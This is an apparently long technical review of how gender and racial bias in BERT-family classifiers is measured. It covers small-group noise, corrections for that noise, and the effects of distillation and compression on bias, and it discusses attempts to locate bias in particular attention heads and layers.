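Random errors in either direction cancel out on average, but their sizes do not. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average size is

average absolute gap = √(2/π) × 0.133 ≈ 0.11

A fair model would thus show an average gap of about 11 percentage points in this occupation, and gaps of up to 26 points in either direction would not be unusual. Most of the uncertainty comes from the men in the test set, so adding women would hardly reduce it.

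| Paralegals in the test set | Average absolute gap from chance |
|---|---|
| 76 women, 14 men | 0.11 |
| Unlimited women, 14 men | 0.10 |
| 14 women, 14 men | 0.14 |
| 45 women, 45 men | 0.08 |
| 670 women, 670 men | 0.02 |

Balancing the test set by subsampling increases the noise, as the third row shows. Oversampling leaves the noise at about 0.11, because repeating the same 14 men adds no information. It can also make the noise look smaller, because a standard formula that counted the copies as 76 different men would put the average chance gap at only 0.06.

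Noise inflates a sum of absolute gaps, because every occupation adds some, and it can also inflate a range, such as the EO amplitude across attention heads. But it tends to weaken the correlation between the gaps and the share of women.

The result for race in Li and colleagues' study may partly reflect this noise. About 86% of the people in Adult are white, so a natural sample of 512 includes roughly 72 people who are not. Even if a quarter of them earned more than $50,000, their TPR would be calculated from only 18 people, compared with 128 in the balanced set. If the true TPR were 0.7 for both groups, chance would produce an average gap of about 0.09 in the natural sample and 0.05 in the balanced one. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole result, because high-earning women are also scarce in natural samples and the TPR gap for sex did not rise.

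### Correcting for the noise

The problem gets worse when researchers compare many groups and report the largest difference. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives an example from COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. One model had an equalized odds difference of 1.000, the worst possible score. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 test records, which together contained only 8 of the 1,235 records, reduced it to 0.296.

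Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the largest minus the smallest value, the average deviation and the variance. All six overstated the true differences. When the researchers divided about 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal groups, the overstatement increased with the number of groups, because each group became smaller. A model could therefore seem more biased by language than by age merely because there are more languages than age bands.

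For the variance, Lum and colleagues derive the exact size of the error. If Y_k is the measured performance for group k, μ_k its true value, σ_k its standard error and K the number of groups, then on average

variance of the Y_k = variance of the μ_k + (1/K) Σ σ_k²

The correction is to estimate the last term and subtract it, setting any negative result to zero. With two groups it simplifies to

corrected gap² = measured gap² − σ²(women) − σ²(men)

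For the 90 paralegals, the two error terms add up to about 0.018. A measured gap of 0.20 becomes √(0.040 − 0.018), or about 0.15, and a measured gap of 0.11 becomes zero. The zero means only that the measured gap could be due to chance, so it does not show that the model is fair.

Confidence intervals need a further correction. The bootstrap, a common way to compute them, repeatedly resamples the test data with replacement and recalculates the score each time. This resampling adds noise to the noise already in the data, and Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimate subtracts both. They tested it in simulations with 100 groups, counting how often a 95% interval contained the true variance. The table shows the results for groups of equal size.

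| True situation | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups have equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Performance differs | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

The correction changed the conclusion for a classifier that Lum and colleagues trained on Adult. They compared its TPR across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences for both race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

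The standard error is hard to estimate in very small groups. If a model correctly labels all 14 male paralegals, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 14) = 0, so there would be nothing to subtract for the men. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes testing for statistical parity with a standard large-sample test for big groups and a Bayesian test for small ones, which expresses the uncertainty as a range of plausible values. Dropping small groups is easier, but Lum and colleagues object that it excludes people who may already be marginalised. Small groups can exaggerate bias, but *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) warns that they can also hide differences between groups.

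### How large a test set needs to be

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated how many examples a researcher needs before claiming that a model is biased. The calculation uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value. To conclude with confidence ρ that a measured gap δ is not due to chance, the number of examples n must satisfy

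n > [2σ² + 2Cδ/(3γ)] × ln[2/(1 − ρ)] / δ²

where C is the largest possible cost of an error, γ the share of the smaller group and σ² the variance of the individual examples' contributions to the gap. Ethayarajh applied this to a system that is 5 percentage points more accurate on stereotypical sentences than on others. With two groups of equal size, 95% confidence and the highest possible variance, the system would need 11,903 test sentences, about 3.8 times as many as WinoBias has. By this standard, WinoBias can confirm only gaps of at least 9.75 points.

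These figures are very cautious because real systems rarely have the highest possible variance. With accuracies of 70% and 65%, the ordinary normal approximation requires only about 1,350 sentences, fewer than half the number in WinoBias. It requires about 3,600 if the sentences with 70% accuracy make up only a tenth of the test set. Ethayarajh's bound offers a stronger guarantee, but a measured gap can still be meaningful without meeting it.

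In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) measured the variation directly. They drew 50 samples from Bias in Bios at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies, keeping the same share of each gender in each occupation. They trained 200 DistilBERT models, each on 70% of one sample, and tested each model on the rest of its sample.

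The scores varied most in the smaller samples. Most of the models had a lower TPR for female surgeons than for male surgeons, but some of those trained on small samples had a higher one. A sample of 10,000 biographies contains 51 female surgeons, about 15 of them in the test set. By the calculation used for the paralegals, this gives a standard error of about 0.13, enough to reverse the sign of a moderate gap. Some of the variation also came from the models themselves, because each was trained on different data.

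For small samples, Jourdan and colleagues recommend the group parity gap, also called the statistical parity gap, because it varied much less. But it is steady partly because it reflects the make-up of the data as well as the model's errors. Men are more often surgeons in this dataset, so even a perfect model would have a clear group parity gap for surgeons.

Even with 120,000 biographies, the average TPR, precision and group parity gaps gave conflicting results about which gender the models favoured among nurses, attorneys, architects, poets and software engineers. Replacing first names and gendered words led the models to label more women as surgeons, which raised women's TPR but lowered the precision of the label for women.

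### Equal numbers but unequal difficulty

A test set with as many women as men can still be harder for one gender. GAP tests whether a model can link pronouns to the right person. It has 2,000 passages from Wikipedia, half with feminine pronouns and half with masculine ones. Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2021) found in *The Gap on GAP* that the feminine passages contain more names, 6.30 on average compared with 5.55 in the masculine ones. The correct name is also further from the pronoun in the feminine passages.

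These differences make a program that picks a name at random look biased. Although it ignores gender, its accuracy on feminine passages was 0.849 times its accuracy on masculine ones. For a program that always chose the nearest name, the ratio was 0.776.

Kocijan and colleagues corrected this by weighting the passages. Among passages with a given number of names, or with the correct name in a given position, the weights add up to the same total for each gender, and they are kept as even as possible. Both programs then scored 1.000. Discarding passages to get the same balance would have removed more than 30% of the test set. Swapping the pronouns would have created false statements about real people.

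Weighting can let a few unusual texts influence the score heavily, because some passages received weights above 9. Another version therefore leaves out the most unusual passages. When 16 existing models were retested, most scores changed only slightly, so the flaw that affected the simple programs made little difference to real systems.

The mix of topics in a test set can also affect the bias it measures. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) compared CrowS-Pairs with StereoSet, another test of stereotypes in language models. Giving the different kinds of gender stereotype equal weight raised the correlation between the two tests, so some of their disagreement had come from which stereotypes each included.

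### Balanced or natural?

Researchers disagree about which test sets to use. Orgad and Belinkov prefer balanced sets because the goal is to measure the model's bias, and a skewed test set adds its own skew to the result. Li and colleagues argue that researchers should judge methods for reducing bias mainly on realistic data if the methods are meant for real-world use. They believe balanced tests made earlier methods look better than they were.

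The case for natural data is strongest when the aim is to estimate how many people a model will harm. In the nurse example, the classifier misses 20% of the male nurses and only 10% of the female ones, but on the natural set this amounts to 4 men and 20 women. If a recruiter used the classifier on such a population, the label "nurse" would be right for 88% of the women and 62% of the men who received it. The corresponding figures from the balanced set, 43% and 67%, would not apply to that population.

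But a test set's original proportions represent only the source of its data. The share of women among nurses with online biographies may differ from their share among all nurses or among the applicants for a particular job. Results on a balanced set also depend on how it was balanced, since the precision gap was −24 points after subsampling and −8 points after oversampling.

The dispute matters less for the TPR gap, which has the same expected value whether or not the test set is balanced, if the people within each label remain comparable. The main concern is having enough people from the smaller group. For nurses, collecting more biographies of men is better than discarding biographies of women or duplicating those of men.

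For precision, researchers can combine the two approaches by measuring TPR and FPR for each gender on a set with enough people of both, then using the odds formula to calculate precision for any population they specify. If half of the applicants of each gender were nurses, the classifier in the example would have a precision of 30/31, or 97%, for women and 80/81, or 99%, for men.

This calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same in the new population, which may not be true. The FPR for women depends on the occupations of the women who are not nurses. A classifier is more likely to mistake a physician than a software engineer for a nurse, so a pool of applicants with more female physicians could have more false positives, even with the same number of nurses.

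## Layers and attention heads of BERT and DistilBERT under balanced and imbalanced fine-tuning

A classifier trained on skewed data can treat women and men unequally, but its outputs don't show which parts of the network cause the gap. If a few layers or attention heads were responsible, developers might correct only those. Leteno and colleagues looked for such parts by fine-tuning BERT and DistilBERT on balanced and skewed sets of biographies and comparing the resulting models. No single layer stood out. Some heads seemed to matter more than others, but mainly in rare occupations with a strong gender skew, where the test groups are so small that chance could produce much of this pattern.

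### Two training sets of equal size

The researchers drew two sets from their 217,197 biographies. For the balanced set, they subsampled each of the 28 occupations to equal numbers of women and men. For the imbalanced set, they kept the original gender split but removed biographies of both genders to make the two sets the same size. Class imbalance is the same in both, so any difference between the resulting models should come from the gender split.

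The counts below are estimates. They use the published shares for two occupations and assume that the researchers matched the sizes occupation by occupation.

| | Original | Balanced set | Imbalanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female paralegals | 804 | 151 | 255 |
| Male paralegals | 151 | 151 | 48 |
| Female professors | 31,400 | 31,400 | 28,200 |
| Male professors | 38,600 | 31,400 | 34,600 |

The imbalanced set has a stronger gender skew among paralegals, but it also has only a third as many male paralegals. If a model trained on it does worse on these men, this design cannot show whether that is because the model uses gender as a clue or because it has seen few examples of them.

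Leteno and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 70% of each set. The average equalized odds (EO) difference across the occupations was 0.42 after training on the imbalanced set and 0.13 after training on the balanced one. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this contrast, because by the earlier estimate for paralegals, it adds only about 0.03 more to the average gap in a skewed test group than in a balanced one.

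The value of 0.42 is high compared with other work, such as Orgad and Belinkov's tests of RoBERTa, where the TPR gaps averaged 0.08. A smaller training set or a different way of calculating the score might explain the difference, so the threefold ratio between the two conditions is more informative than either value. Balancing did not eliminate the EO difference. Leteno and colleagues also point out that developers cannot keep splitting a dataset into smaller groups to balance several attributes at once.

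### Comparing the layers

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two models fine-tuned on the same biographies still differ a little. To account for this, the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, which fix these choices. They compared pairs of imbalanced models, pairs of balanced models, and mixed pairs with one of each. If the mixed pairs differed more than the others at a layer, that layer would be a likely place for the bias.

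They used one distance for attention and another for the vectors. For each token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over all the tokens in the text, so its weights form a probability distribution. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two such distributions, P and Q, with their average M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For example, if a head building the new vector for "support" gives 60% of its weight to "patient" and 40% to "surgery" in one model, but 40% and 60% in the other, the divergence is about 0.03. The researchers averaged these values over all tokens, heads and biographies to get one number per layer.

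The other distance, called SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), compares hidden states, the vectors that a layer produces. It first finds the main directions in which each model's vectors vary. It then pairs directions from the two models so that their values for the same text correlate as strongly as possible. If ρ_j is the correlation of pair j and c is the number of dimensions, then

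SVCCA distance = 1 − (1/c) Σ ρ_j

Zero means that the two sets of vectors contain the same information, even if the models store it in different dimensions.

Both distances were larger in the later layers. Attention divergence peaked in the second-to-last layer, and SVCCA distance peaked in the last ones. DistilBERT had the same pattern. Pairs of models trained on the same data had it too, so this does not show where the bias is. The pattern fits earlier findings that fine-tuning mainly changes the later layers.

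The mixed pairs differed slightly, but not significantly, more than the same-condition pairs, and the extra difference was about the same in every layer. The results supported neither of Leteno and colleagues' hypotheses, that one or more layers would stand out and that distillation would amplify the bias in DistilBERT's hidden states.

Even the slight extra difference may come from the choice of texts rather than from gender. The balanced and imbalanced sets contain partly different people, so the two models in a mixed pair learned from different texts. A useful control would compare two imbalanced models trained on different people. If they differed as much as a mixed pair, the choice of texts would explain the result.

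The test could also miss a real effect because both distances average over many values. If two models' representations were perfectly correlated in 767 of 768 directions and uncorrelated in the one that encodes gender, the SVCCA distance would be 1/768, or about 0.001. If one of a layer's 12 heads completely changed its attention for two tokens, such as "she" and "her", in a biography of 72 tokens, the layer's average divergence would rise by 2/(72 × 12), or about 0.002. Changes this small could still alter a prediction if the classification layer gave them a large weight. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large change concentrated in one layer, but weak evidence that gender bias is spread evenly over all layers.

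The researchers also measured how strongly the [CLS] token attended to "he" and "she", and which words it attended to most. Neither analysis gave convincing results.

### Switching off attention heads

In the second experiment, Leteno and colleagues set all the attention weights of head 1 to zero in every layer of the fine-tuned model and tested the model on new biographies. They then restored the head and repeated the test for each of heads 2 to 12. If a head contributed to the bias, switching it off should make the predictions fairer.

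Before any ablation, the EO difference was well above average in some of the most skewed occupations. BERT and DistilBERT had similar F-scores and, in most occupations, similar EO differences. In the most skewed occupations, DistilBERT's EO difference was lower than or equal to BERT's.

Switching off a head changed the EO difference by different amounts for different heads and occupations. An occupation's EO amplitude is the range of its EO differences across the twelve ablations. For example, if the EO difference for paralegals went from 0.20 to 0.45, the amplitude would be 0.25. A low amplitude means that the EO difference is about the same whichever head is switched off.

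Amplitude was largest under double imbalance, in occupations that were both rare and strongly skewed. It was larger in BERT than in DistilBERT. In the models trained on balanced data, it still rose as occupations became rarer, especially in BERT. The researchers conclude that heads generally contribute about equally to bias, except under double imbalance, where some heads are much fairer than others.

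The heads that mattered changed when the researchers fine-tuned the network again, and switching off a given head no longer had the same effect. The heads had not simply been renumbered, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights, so head 5 of a layer is the same head at the start of each run. The researchers also found no relation between the change in F-score and the change in EO difference when they switched off a head.

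### What each ablation removes

Each of these ablations removes one head from every layer at once, which is 12 of BERT's 144 heads or 6 of DistilBERT's 72. Heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection. If one of the removed heads increased bias and another reduced it, their effects could cancel out, and neither would show up in the results.

The finding that heads contribute about equally therefore applies to 12 arbitrary groups of heads. Averaging over a group tends to hide differences between its heads. *Bias A-head?* (2023) scored each of BERT's 144 heads separately, using a different measure of bias, and found that a few scored much higher than the rest.

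A head with all its weights set to zero contributes nothing to any token, which never happened during training. Some of the change in the EO difference may come from this disruption. Replacing the head's output with its average over many biographies would be less disruptive, because it removes what the head adds about a particular text but keeps the input to later layers closer to normal.

### How much amplitude chance could produce

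The occupations with the largest amplitude also have the fewest people in the test set. If the researchers held out 30% of each occupation, the imbalanced test set had about 76 female and 14 male paralegals. One changed prediction about a male paralegal would move the men's true positive rate (TPR) by 7 percentage points. For professors, with about 10,400 men in the test set, one changed prediction would move it by about 0.01 points.

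Twelve ablations give chance twelve opportunities to produce an extreme value. Suppose that each ablation changes whether the model is right about 5% of an occupation's members, equally often for better and for worse, regardless of gender. No head is then more biased than another. The typical random change in the TPR gap is

standard deviation = √(0.05/women + 0.05/men)

which is about 0.065 for the paralegals. The range of twelve independent, normally distributed values is on average 3.26 times their standard deviation, so the expected amplitude is about 0.21.

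| Test group | Women | Men | Effect of one changed man on men's TPR (points) | Amplitude from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegals, imbalanced | 76 | 14 | 7.1 | 0.21 |
| Paralegals, balanced | 45 | 45 | 2.2 | 0.15 |
| Professors, imbalanced | 8,460 | 10,390 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Professors, balanced | 9,430 | 9,430 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

These estimates are rough because the 5% is invented, and the test groups may have been larger if the researchers tested the models on different data. The absolute value in the EO formula would also lower the expected amplitude by up to about 40% if the original gap was close to zero. But the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. Chance alone produces four results that Leteno and colleagues found: amplitude is larger when an occupation is rare, it is larger still when the occupation is skewed, it rises with rarity in balanced data, and different heads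 stand out after each round of fine-tuning.

The difference between BERT and DistilBERT is harder to attribute to chance, since the test groups were presumably the same for both. But the amplitude expected from chance also depends on how many predictions an ablation changes. If an ablation changed 2.5% of predictions in DistilBERT and 5% in BERT, the expected amplitudes for paralegals would be 0.15 and 0.21 respectively, even if neither model had particularly biased heads.

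None of this rules out a real effect. A model that has learned from few male paralegals may be less certain about them, so a small change in the network could alter more of its predictions about men than about women. Some heads may also really carry more gender information than others. The researchers could separate these possibilities from chance in several ways:

- Draw 76 female and 14 male professors at random, many times, and compute the amplitude for each sample. If it is as large as for paralegals, group size is enough to explain the result.
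- Shuffle the gender labels among the paralegals in the test set and recompute the range of the gaps, keeping their signs. Only a range well above the shuffled ones would point to a link between heads and gender.
- Choose the most biased heads using half of the test set, and measure the effect of removing them on the other half.

### Why DistilBERT's heads might be more alike

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as from the hidden word, which is the only target in ordinary pretraining. For "The patient thanked the ___", the teacher might give "nurse" 50%, "doctor" 40% and "surgeon" 5%. The student learns from these probabilities which other words fit nearly as well as the hidden one. It can also learn stereotypes from them, for example if the teacher gives "nurse"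 a higher probability in sentences with "she".

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*, give DistilBERT's training objective as a sum of three errors:

Loss = L_ce + L_mlm + L_cos

L_ce measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, L_mlm measures how badly the student predicts the hidden words, and L_cos measures how much its output vectors differ in direction from the teacher's. These losses are used only during pretraining. Leteno and colleagues then fine-tuned DistilBERT on the biographies in the same way as BERT, so distillation could affect their results only through the student's size and starting weights.

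DistilBERT's heads may be more even because it has half as many as BERT, too few for some to specialize in rare cases, so each head handles a mix of cases. Another possible explanation is regularization, which is any constraint that keeps a model from fitting the quirks of its training data too closely. In *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?*, Xu and Hu (2022) found that distilling GPT-2, an early generative model from OpenAI, consistently reduced toxicity and bias in its output, and they suggest regularization as a reason. The head ablations did not test either explanation.

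There is also a plausible argument that distillation should harm rare groups. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* that rare behaviours receive less supervision than dominant ones when a student model learns from its teacher, and that the student's limited capacity makes this worse. They were writing about truthfulness and ethics, but the same reasoning would apply to a rare group such as male paralegals.

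### Stereotype scores after compression

Studies of DistilBERT have reported conflicting results even when they used the same test. *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias* (Gonçalves and Strubell, 2023) and *A Comparative Study on the Impact of Model Compression Techniques on Fairness* (Ramesh, Chavan and colleagues, 2023) both tested it on CrowS-Pairs. The scores below are the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the more stereotyped sentence, so 50 is ideal.

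| Attribute | BERT (both studies) | DistilBERT, Gonçalves and Strubell | DistilBERT, Ramesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 57.25 | 51.15 | 56.87 |
| Race | 62.33 | 46.99 | 60.97 |
| Religion | 62.86 | 58.10 | 66.67 |

The scores for BERT are identical, so the two teams probably ran the test in the same way, but they may have used different releases of DistilBERT. Distillation appears to nearly remove gender bias in one set of results, while in the other it appears to hardly change gender bias and to increase religious bias.

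A model's stereotype score can also fall because its language ability has declined. Gonçalves and Strubell found that distillation greatly reduced both bias and language ability on StereoSet, which measures language ability by how often a model prefers a meaningful word to an unrelated one. Among the uncompressed Pythia models, the gender stereotype score rose from 59.8 at 70 million parameters to 69.0 at 6.9 billion, and language ability generally rose too.

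*DiFair* (2023) explains how this can happen when a model fills in a missing word. The test includes some sentences in which either gender would fit and others in which only one is correct. Distillation lowered scores on the second kind by more than 25%. Suppose that, where either gender fits, BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.40 and "she" 0.20, while a weaker model gives them 0.04 and 0.02. The difference falls from 0.20 to 0.02, although "he" is still twice as likely as "she" in both models. *UniComp* (2026) found a similar problem in newer models. Some compressed models scored better on a test designed to make them favor one social group, probably because compression had made them worse at following instructions.

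### Controlled distillation experiments

Released models differ in many ways besides size, so Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022) trained their own in *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*. They fine-tuned three BERT teachers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, then distilled each teacher into students with 1 to 12 layers. One of their bias tests had about 1.9 million sentence pairs, such as "The physician bought a car" and "The woman bought a car". The correct answer is "neither", because the first sentence does not reveal the physician's gender.

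Students with 6 to 12 layers were often more biased than their teachers. On most tests, bias was highest at 4 layers. Students with fewer layers were mostly less biased but also much less accurate. Small size cannot be the whole explanation, because even students with 12 layers, as many as their teacher, were often more biased. Part of the reason may be that these students began with random weights, without BERT's pretraining.

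The bias scores also varied greatly between runs, especially among the teachers. The test set was huge, so this probably wasn't caused by too few test sentences. Fine-tuning can apparently produce models with different amounts of bias, so comparing a single BERT with a single DistilBERT is not very informative.

Ahn and colleagues examined model size and training objective separately. They measured how close the models' vectors for male and female words were to those for words about careers, mathematics and science. Student models with fewer layers were more biased, with a correlation of −0.82 between the number of layers and the bias score. Removing L_ce, the part of the objective that trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, reduced the average bias score from 0.99 to 0.67. It also lowered the average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 76.7 to 75.2.

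Results varied widely across the tests behind that average. Without L_ce, the link between first names and mathematics fell from 1.43 to 0.14, but the link between pronouns and mathematics rose from 0.91 to 1.15. Blending the male and female versions of gendered words during distillation reduced the average to 0.74 without lowering the GLUE score. The bias measures are all intrinsic, so the effect on predictions about people's jobs is unknown.

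In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested the outputs of students distilled from BERT and T5, another language model, at several sizes. They compared performance on ordinary test data with performance on examples where a misleading clue gives the wrong answer. The students generally relied more on such clues than their teachers did. A larger teacher did not always help, and for the smallest students it widened the gap between the two kinds of test data from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Compared with training without a teacher, distillation improved performance on ordinary data but made little difference on the misleading examples.

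### Compression and the smallest groups

*Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto, 2024) is the closest test of Leteno and colleagues' claim about rare groups. Gee and colleagues compared BERT with 18 compressed versions, each trained with five random seeds. The compression methods were distillation, pruning (which removes parts of the network) and quantization (which stores its numbers less precisely). For each dataset, they reported accuracy on the worst-performing group, with groups defined by label and attribute.

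MultiNLI contains sentence pairs like those in the previous experiment, and its attribute is whether the second sentence has a negation such as "never". In CivilComments, the attribute is whether a comment mentions an identity. SCOTUS contains US Supreme Court opinions labelled by topic, and its attribute is whether the decision was liberal or conservative.

| Model | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, worst group | SCOTUS, worst group |
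|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 64.1% | 52.2% | 50.4% |
| DistilBERT | 58.4% | 50.4% | 46.4% |
| TinyBERT, 6 layers | 72.7% | 52.7% | 29.8% |
| BERT with 40% of heads pruned | 60.9% | 54.6% | 50.0% |
| BERT quantized after training | 58.5% | 37.0% | 3.3% |
| BERT trained for quantization | 57.3% | 60.2% | 43.2% |

On CivilComments, 11 of the 18 compressed models did better than BERT for the worst group. Gee and colleagues suggest that BERT easily overfits this dataset and that a smaller model generalizes better, which is the regularization argument again. However, DistilBERT did worse than BERT on all three datasets, including this one.

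The SCOTUS column is unreliable for the same reason as the amplitude for paralegals. The smallest SCOTUS group has three test documents, and several others have four to six. The smallest test group has 886 sentence pairs in MultiNLI and 6,063 comments in CivilComments, so those results are much more reliable.

Average accuracy can hide these changes. On CivilComments, quantizing BERT after training reduced average accuracy by only half a point but worst-group accuracy by 15 points. The compression method matters as much as the model's size. DistilBERT and the 6-layer TinyBERT each have about 67 million parameters, yet their worst-group accuracies on MultiNLI differ by 14 points. Gee and colleagues suspect that TinyBERT's developers had already trained the released version on MultiNLI, because the version Gee and colleagues trained themselves reached only 54.0%.

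DistilBERT also did poorly when Ramesh and colleagues tested toxic comment detection. They measured how often a model scored a toxic comment higher than a harmless one. When both comments mentioned an identity group, this rate fell from 0.918 for BERT to 0.878 for DistilBERT, the largest drop among the compressed models. When only the toxic comment did, the rate barely changed, from 0.975 to 0.972. DistilBERT's problem was therefore mainly that it gave high scores to harmless comments about identity groups. MiniLM, which was distilled by a different method, scored 0.917 when both comments mentioned a group, almost the same as BERT. Results for multilingual models varied by language.

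Results for images and speech are also mixed. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, found that distillation significantly changed accuracy for up to 41% of the classes in image datasets, even when the classes were balanced. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) reports that distilling OpenAI's Whisper speech recognition models narrowed the gaps between demographic groups in 21 of 27 comparisons and clearly widened them in 4, but increased every group's error rate. If, for example, two groups' error rates rise from 10% and 20% to 15% and 27%, the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.8, even though the difference grows from 10 to 12 percentage points.

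Results for other forms of compression also conflict. Gonçalves and Strubell found that quantization generally lowered stereotype scores, but *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that it increased stereotyping and unfair treatment while reducing toxicity. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) still calls the effect of compression on bias an open question, and cites two direct comparisons in which pruning was riskier than quantization.

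### Advice for developers

Leteno and colleagues recommend DistilBERT for datasets with rare, strongly skewed labels. The evidence for this is weak. DistilBERT had a lower or equal EO difference in the most skewed occupations, but some of those had very few people to test on. Its amplitude was also lower, though chance may partly explain that. DistilBERT did worse than BERT on the larger groups in MultiNLI and CivilComments. A developer choosing between the two would need to test both on their task, with several random seeds.

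They also advise against removing the heads that seem most biased, because this could seriously harm the model's performance. The pruning results suggest that developers can avoid this harm by retraining the model afterwards. Gee and colleagues removed 40% of BERT's heads and retrained it, losing at most 1.6 points of average accuracy on any of the three datasets. But they removed the heads with the smallest weights, not the most biased ones. A better reason for caution is that a head that appears to cause bias in one fine-tuned model may not do so in another.

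Their advice to evaluate each occupation separately is better supported, because an average over 28 occupations can hide a large gap in one of them. But evaluating paralegals separately would require many more than 14 men.

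## Whether the biased components found depend on the data used to find them

Leteno and colleagues found no layer or attention head that carried gender bias in every fine-tuned model. Other researchers report that bias is concentrated in a few heads or layers. Both findings can be true if each trained model concentrates its bias somewhere, but where depends on the training run and the text used to find it. The evidence mostly supports this explanation, although the concentration is weaker than some of the studies suggest.

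### How researchers locate bias

One method gives each head a score based on gradients. *Bias A-head?*, which appeared in 2023 and in its published form in 2025, multiplies every head's output by a number m. The head works normally at m = 1 and is off at m = 0. Bias is measured with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which checks whether the vectors of stereotypically female words, such as "emotional", lie closer to those of female words such as "she". For each word w,

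s(w) = average similarity to female words − average similarity to male words

SEAT = (average s of female-stereotyped words − average s of male-stereotyped words) / standard deviation of s

head score = ∂|SEAT| / ∂m

A positive score means that turning the head down slightly would reduce the measured bias. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores of all the heads. In pretrained BERT, 45 of the 144 heads (31%) had positive scores, and these heads appeared in every layer. The table shows the effect of switching heads off. Lower perplexity is better.

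| Heads switched off | SEAT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 with the highest scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 3 with the lowest scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| 3 at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

The three top heads clearly mattered more than random ones, but removing them left about 90% of the SEAT score. Removing the other 42 brought no further improvement. A gradient describes a small change to one head, so it may not predict the effect of removing many heads completely.

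A second method swaps activations, the values that components produce, between two sentences. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues first used it to locate gender bias in 2020. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, applied it to GPT-2 Small, which also has 144 heads:

1. Run the model on "The nurse said that" and record the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word.
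2. Run it on "The man said that" and save each head's output at the last word.
3. Run the first sentence again with one head's output replaced by the saved one, and record the probabilities again.

The effect of a head is the average of

[P(he)/P(she) after the swap] / [P(he)/P(she) before the swap] − 1

with the pronouns reversed for stereotypically male jobs. If the swap raises the ratio from 0.2 to 0.3, the effect is 0.5. Chintam and colleagues used 5,083 sentences, built from 17 templates and 299 professions, and selected the ten heads (7%) with the largest effects. They also selected heads with two other methods, one that removes unimportant connections and one that learns which heads to swap together. Five heads appeared in all three lists. Three random lists of ten would share 0.05 heads on average, or 0.4 if they all came from the last four layers. The methods therefore agree much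 more than chance would predict, but they all used the same sentences.

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, scored the connections that carry one component's output to another. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of these, GPT-2 Large 810,703 and Llama-2, a model from Meta, about 1.6 million. For gender, the prompts placed 320 professions in sentences such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded". The researchers estimated how much the output would change if one connection carried the signal from a neutral version of the prompt, with "broadcaster" in place of "doctor":

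importance = | bias with the replaced signal − bias with the normal signal |

Chandna and colleagues measured bias as the total probability of male words among the ten most likely next words. Removing the top 40% of connections cut this total by more than 90% in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, while GPT-2 Large required removing 60%. They conclude that bias is localised, but 40% of the connections in GPT-2 Small is about 13,000. They don't report the effect of removing random connections for comparison, and a badly damaged model might also assign less probability to male words.

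Replacing the signals in 400 connections of GPT-2 Small (1.2% of the total) reduced gender bias by 20% to 22%. Doing the same to 3,000 connections in Llama-2 (0.2%) reduced it by 25% to 29%, but 1,000 connections in GPT-2 Large (0.1%) gave a reduction of only 1% to 3%. All three models also did worse on tests of grammar and name recognition, so some of these connections serve other purposes.

### Whether removing the components reduces bias

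Components can contain information about a stereotype without having much influence on the output. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) showed this for GPT-2 Small and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. A probe trained on the heads' outputs distinguished stereotypical from anti-stereotypical sentences in StereoSet with 73% accuracy for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. D'Souza then estimated each head's contribution to the probe by adding heads in many random orders, and did the same for individual neurons, the single numbers within a head's output.

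Deleting the top 20% of heads, or about 5% of neurons, reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. But switching off the top neurons in the language models only lowered how often the models preferred the stereotypical sentence from 55.97% to 55.85% for GPT-2 and from 58.22% to 57.68% for Llama. D'Souza suggests that the same information reaches the output by other routes. In GPT-2, a probe using the word vectors that enter the first layer was already right 73% of the time.

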